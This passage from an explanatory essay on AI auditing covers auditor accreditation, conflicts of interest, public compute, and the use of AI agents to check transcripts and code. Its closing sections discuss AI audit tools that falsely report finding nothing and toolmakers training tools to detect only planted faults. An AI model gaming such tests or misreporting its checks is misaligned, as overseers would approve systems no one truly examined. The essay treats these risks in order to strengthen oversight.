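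Their suggested fields don't include differential privacy, formal verification or zero-knowledge proofs. An information security endorsement might cover these, but a good network tester could easily overlook the missing condition in a proof of max(0, x). A useful credential would have to list the mechanisms its holder can check.

The UK has also started with individual auditors. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), the British government promised to bring together organisations to develop a code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need and the basis for professional certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. That would pay for about a dozen AAL-2 audits at Brundage and colleagues' prices, so it can support research but not a national inspection service.

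Accreditation could certify people in methods that don't work. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become less accurate as systems grow more complex. But an examiner can test people on hash chains or machine-checked proofs by setting a problem with a known answer. Accreditation may therefore be more useful for software mechanisms than for general judgements about safety.

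Many of the best candidates have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. A cooling-off period, during which people can't move between a company and its auditor, reduces the temptation to protect an old employer or impress a future one. California's law bars people from auditing work for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. An early draft also banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but legislators dropped this. Auditors can't look for a job with the company during the audit, but they could apply as soon as it ends.

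Long cooling-off periods for former employees would shrink an already small pool of checkers. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees answer narrow technical questions as subcontractors, while the lead auditor holds no shares in the company. This makes sense for components that few outsiders understand, such as an enclave's start-up code. The lead auditor would still need to know enough to notice if a subcontractor was being too lenient with a former team.

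The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, relies more on disclosure, requiring evaluators to reveal conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a company. Disclosure takes little effort and helps readers decide how sceptical to be, but if every qualified evaluator has a conflict, it doesn't give them a better one to choose.

Academics also need computers, which governments can supply more quickly than they can supply experts. Goyal and colleagues used 3,700 hours of graphics-processor time for their experiments. The UK's publicly funded Isambard-AI supercomputer, which has 5,448 processors, could provide that in about 40 minutes if its processors ran at the same speed. Public computers are therefore a good way to support research on open models and on auditing methods.

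### Using AI to stretch scarce experts

AI agents can already do some of the checking, such as reading thousands of transcripts, searching code for faults or watching a public model for changes that the developer hasn't announced. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to rely heavily on automation because the AI industry is growing much faster than the accounting profession did.

The savings are greatest when a person or a simple program can confirm the result. If an agent produces an input that supposedly breaks an enclave's software, an engineer can try it. If an agent writes a formal proof, Lean can check every step, and the expert only has to examine the statement and assumptions. Even an unreliable tool can be useful in these cases, because its mistakes waste a little time but don't end up in the audit's conclusions.

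A tool that reports finding nothing is much harder to rely on. If its work were as unreliable as that of METR's agents in the Hugging Face investigation, an auditor who accepted it unchecked could approve a system that no person had really examined.

Spot checks help, but they can take a lot of reading. Suppose an agent clears 1,200 transcripts, and an expert rereads 60 of them at random and finds no problems. The expert can then be 95% confident that the agent missed problems in fewer than about 5% of the transcripts. That could still be nearly 60 transcripts, and one might contain the start of an attack. To lower the limit to 1%, the expert would have to read about 300, which is still only a quarter of the original work. Both limits hold only if the expert notices every problem in the transcripts he or she reads.

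A supervisor could also test the tools directly by planting faults. It might add 20 falsified entries to a set of logs and see how many each auditor's tool finds. The supervisor would have to keep the planted faults secret and replace them often, because a toolmaker could otherwise train its tool to find those particular faults. A good score would also be only weak evidence that a tool can find kinds of faults the supervisor didn't plant.

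Someone independent of the AI developers would need to run these tests, because the most capable tools usually come from the companies being examined. If an auditor used a competitor's model instead, the competitor might gain from a harsh verdict, and sending it confidential transcripts could leak secrets the auditor had promised to protect. Running open-weight models on the auditor's own computers would avoid the leak, but the best of them are some months behind the most capable models.

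Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI tool could analyse information too sensitive for a company to share with human auditors. The tool would give the auditors only a summary. This might persuade a company to open records it would otherwise withhold, but the auditors couldn't read the records themselves to see what the tool had missed. They would need strong evidence from other tests that the tool was reliable, and some assurance that the company hadn't altered it.
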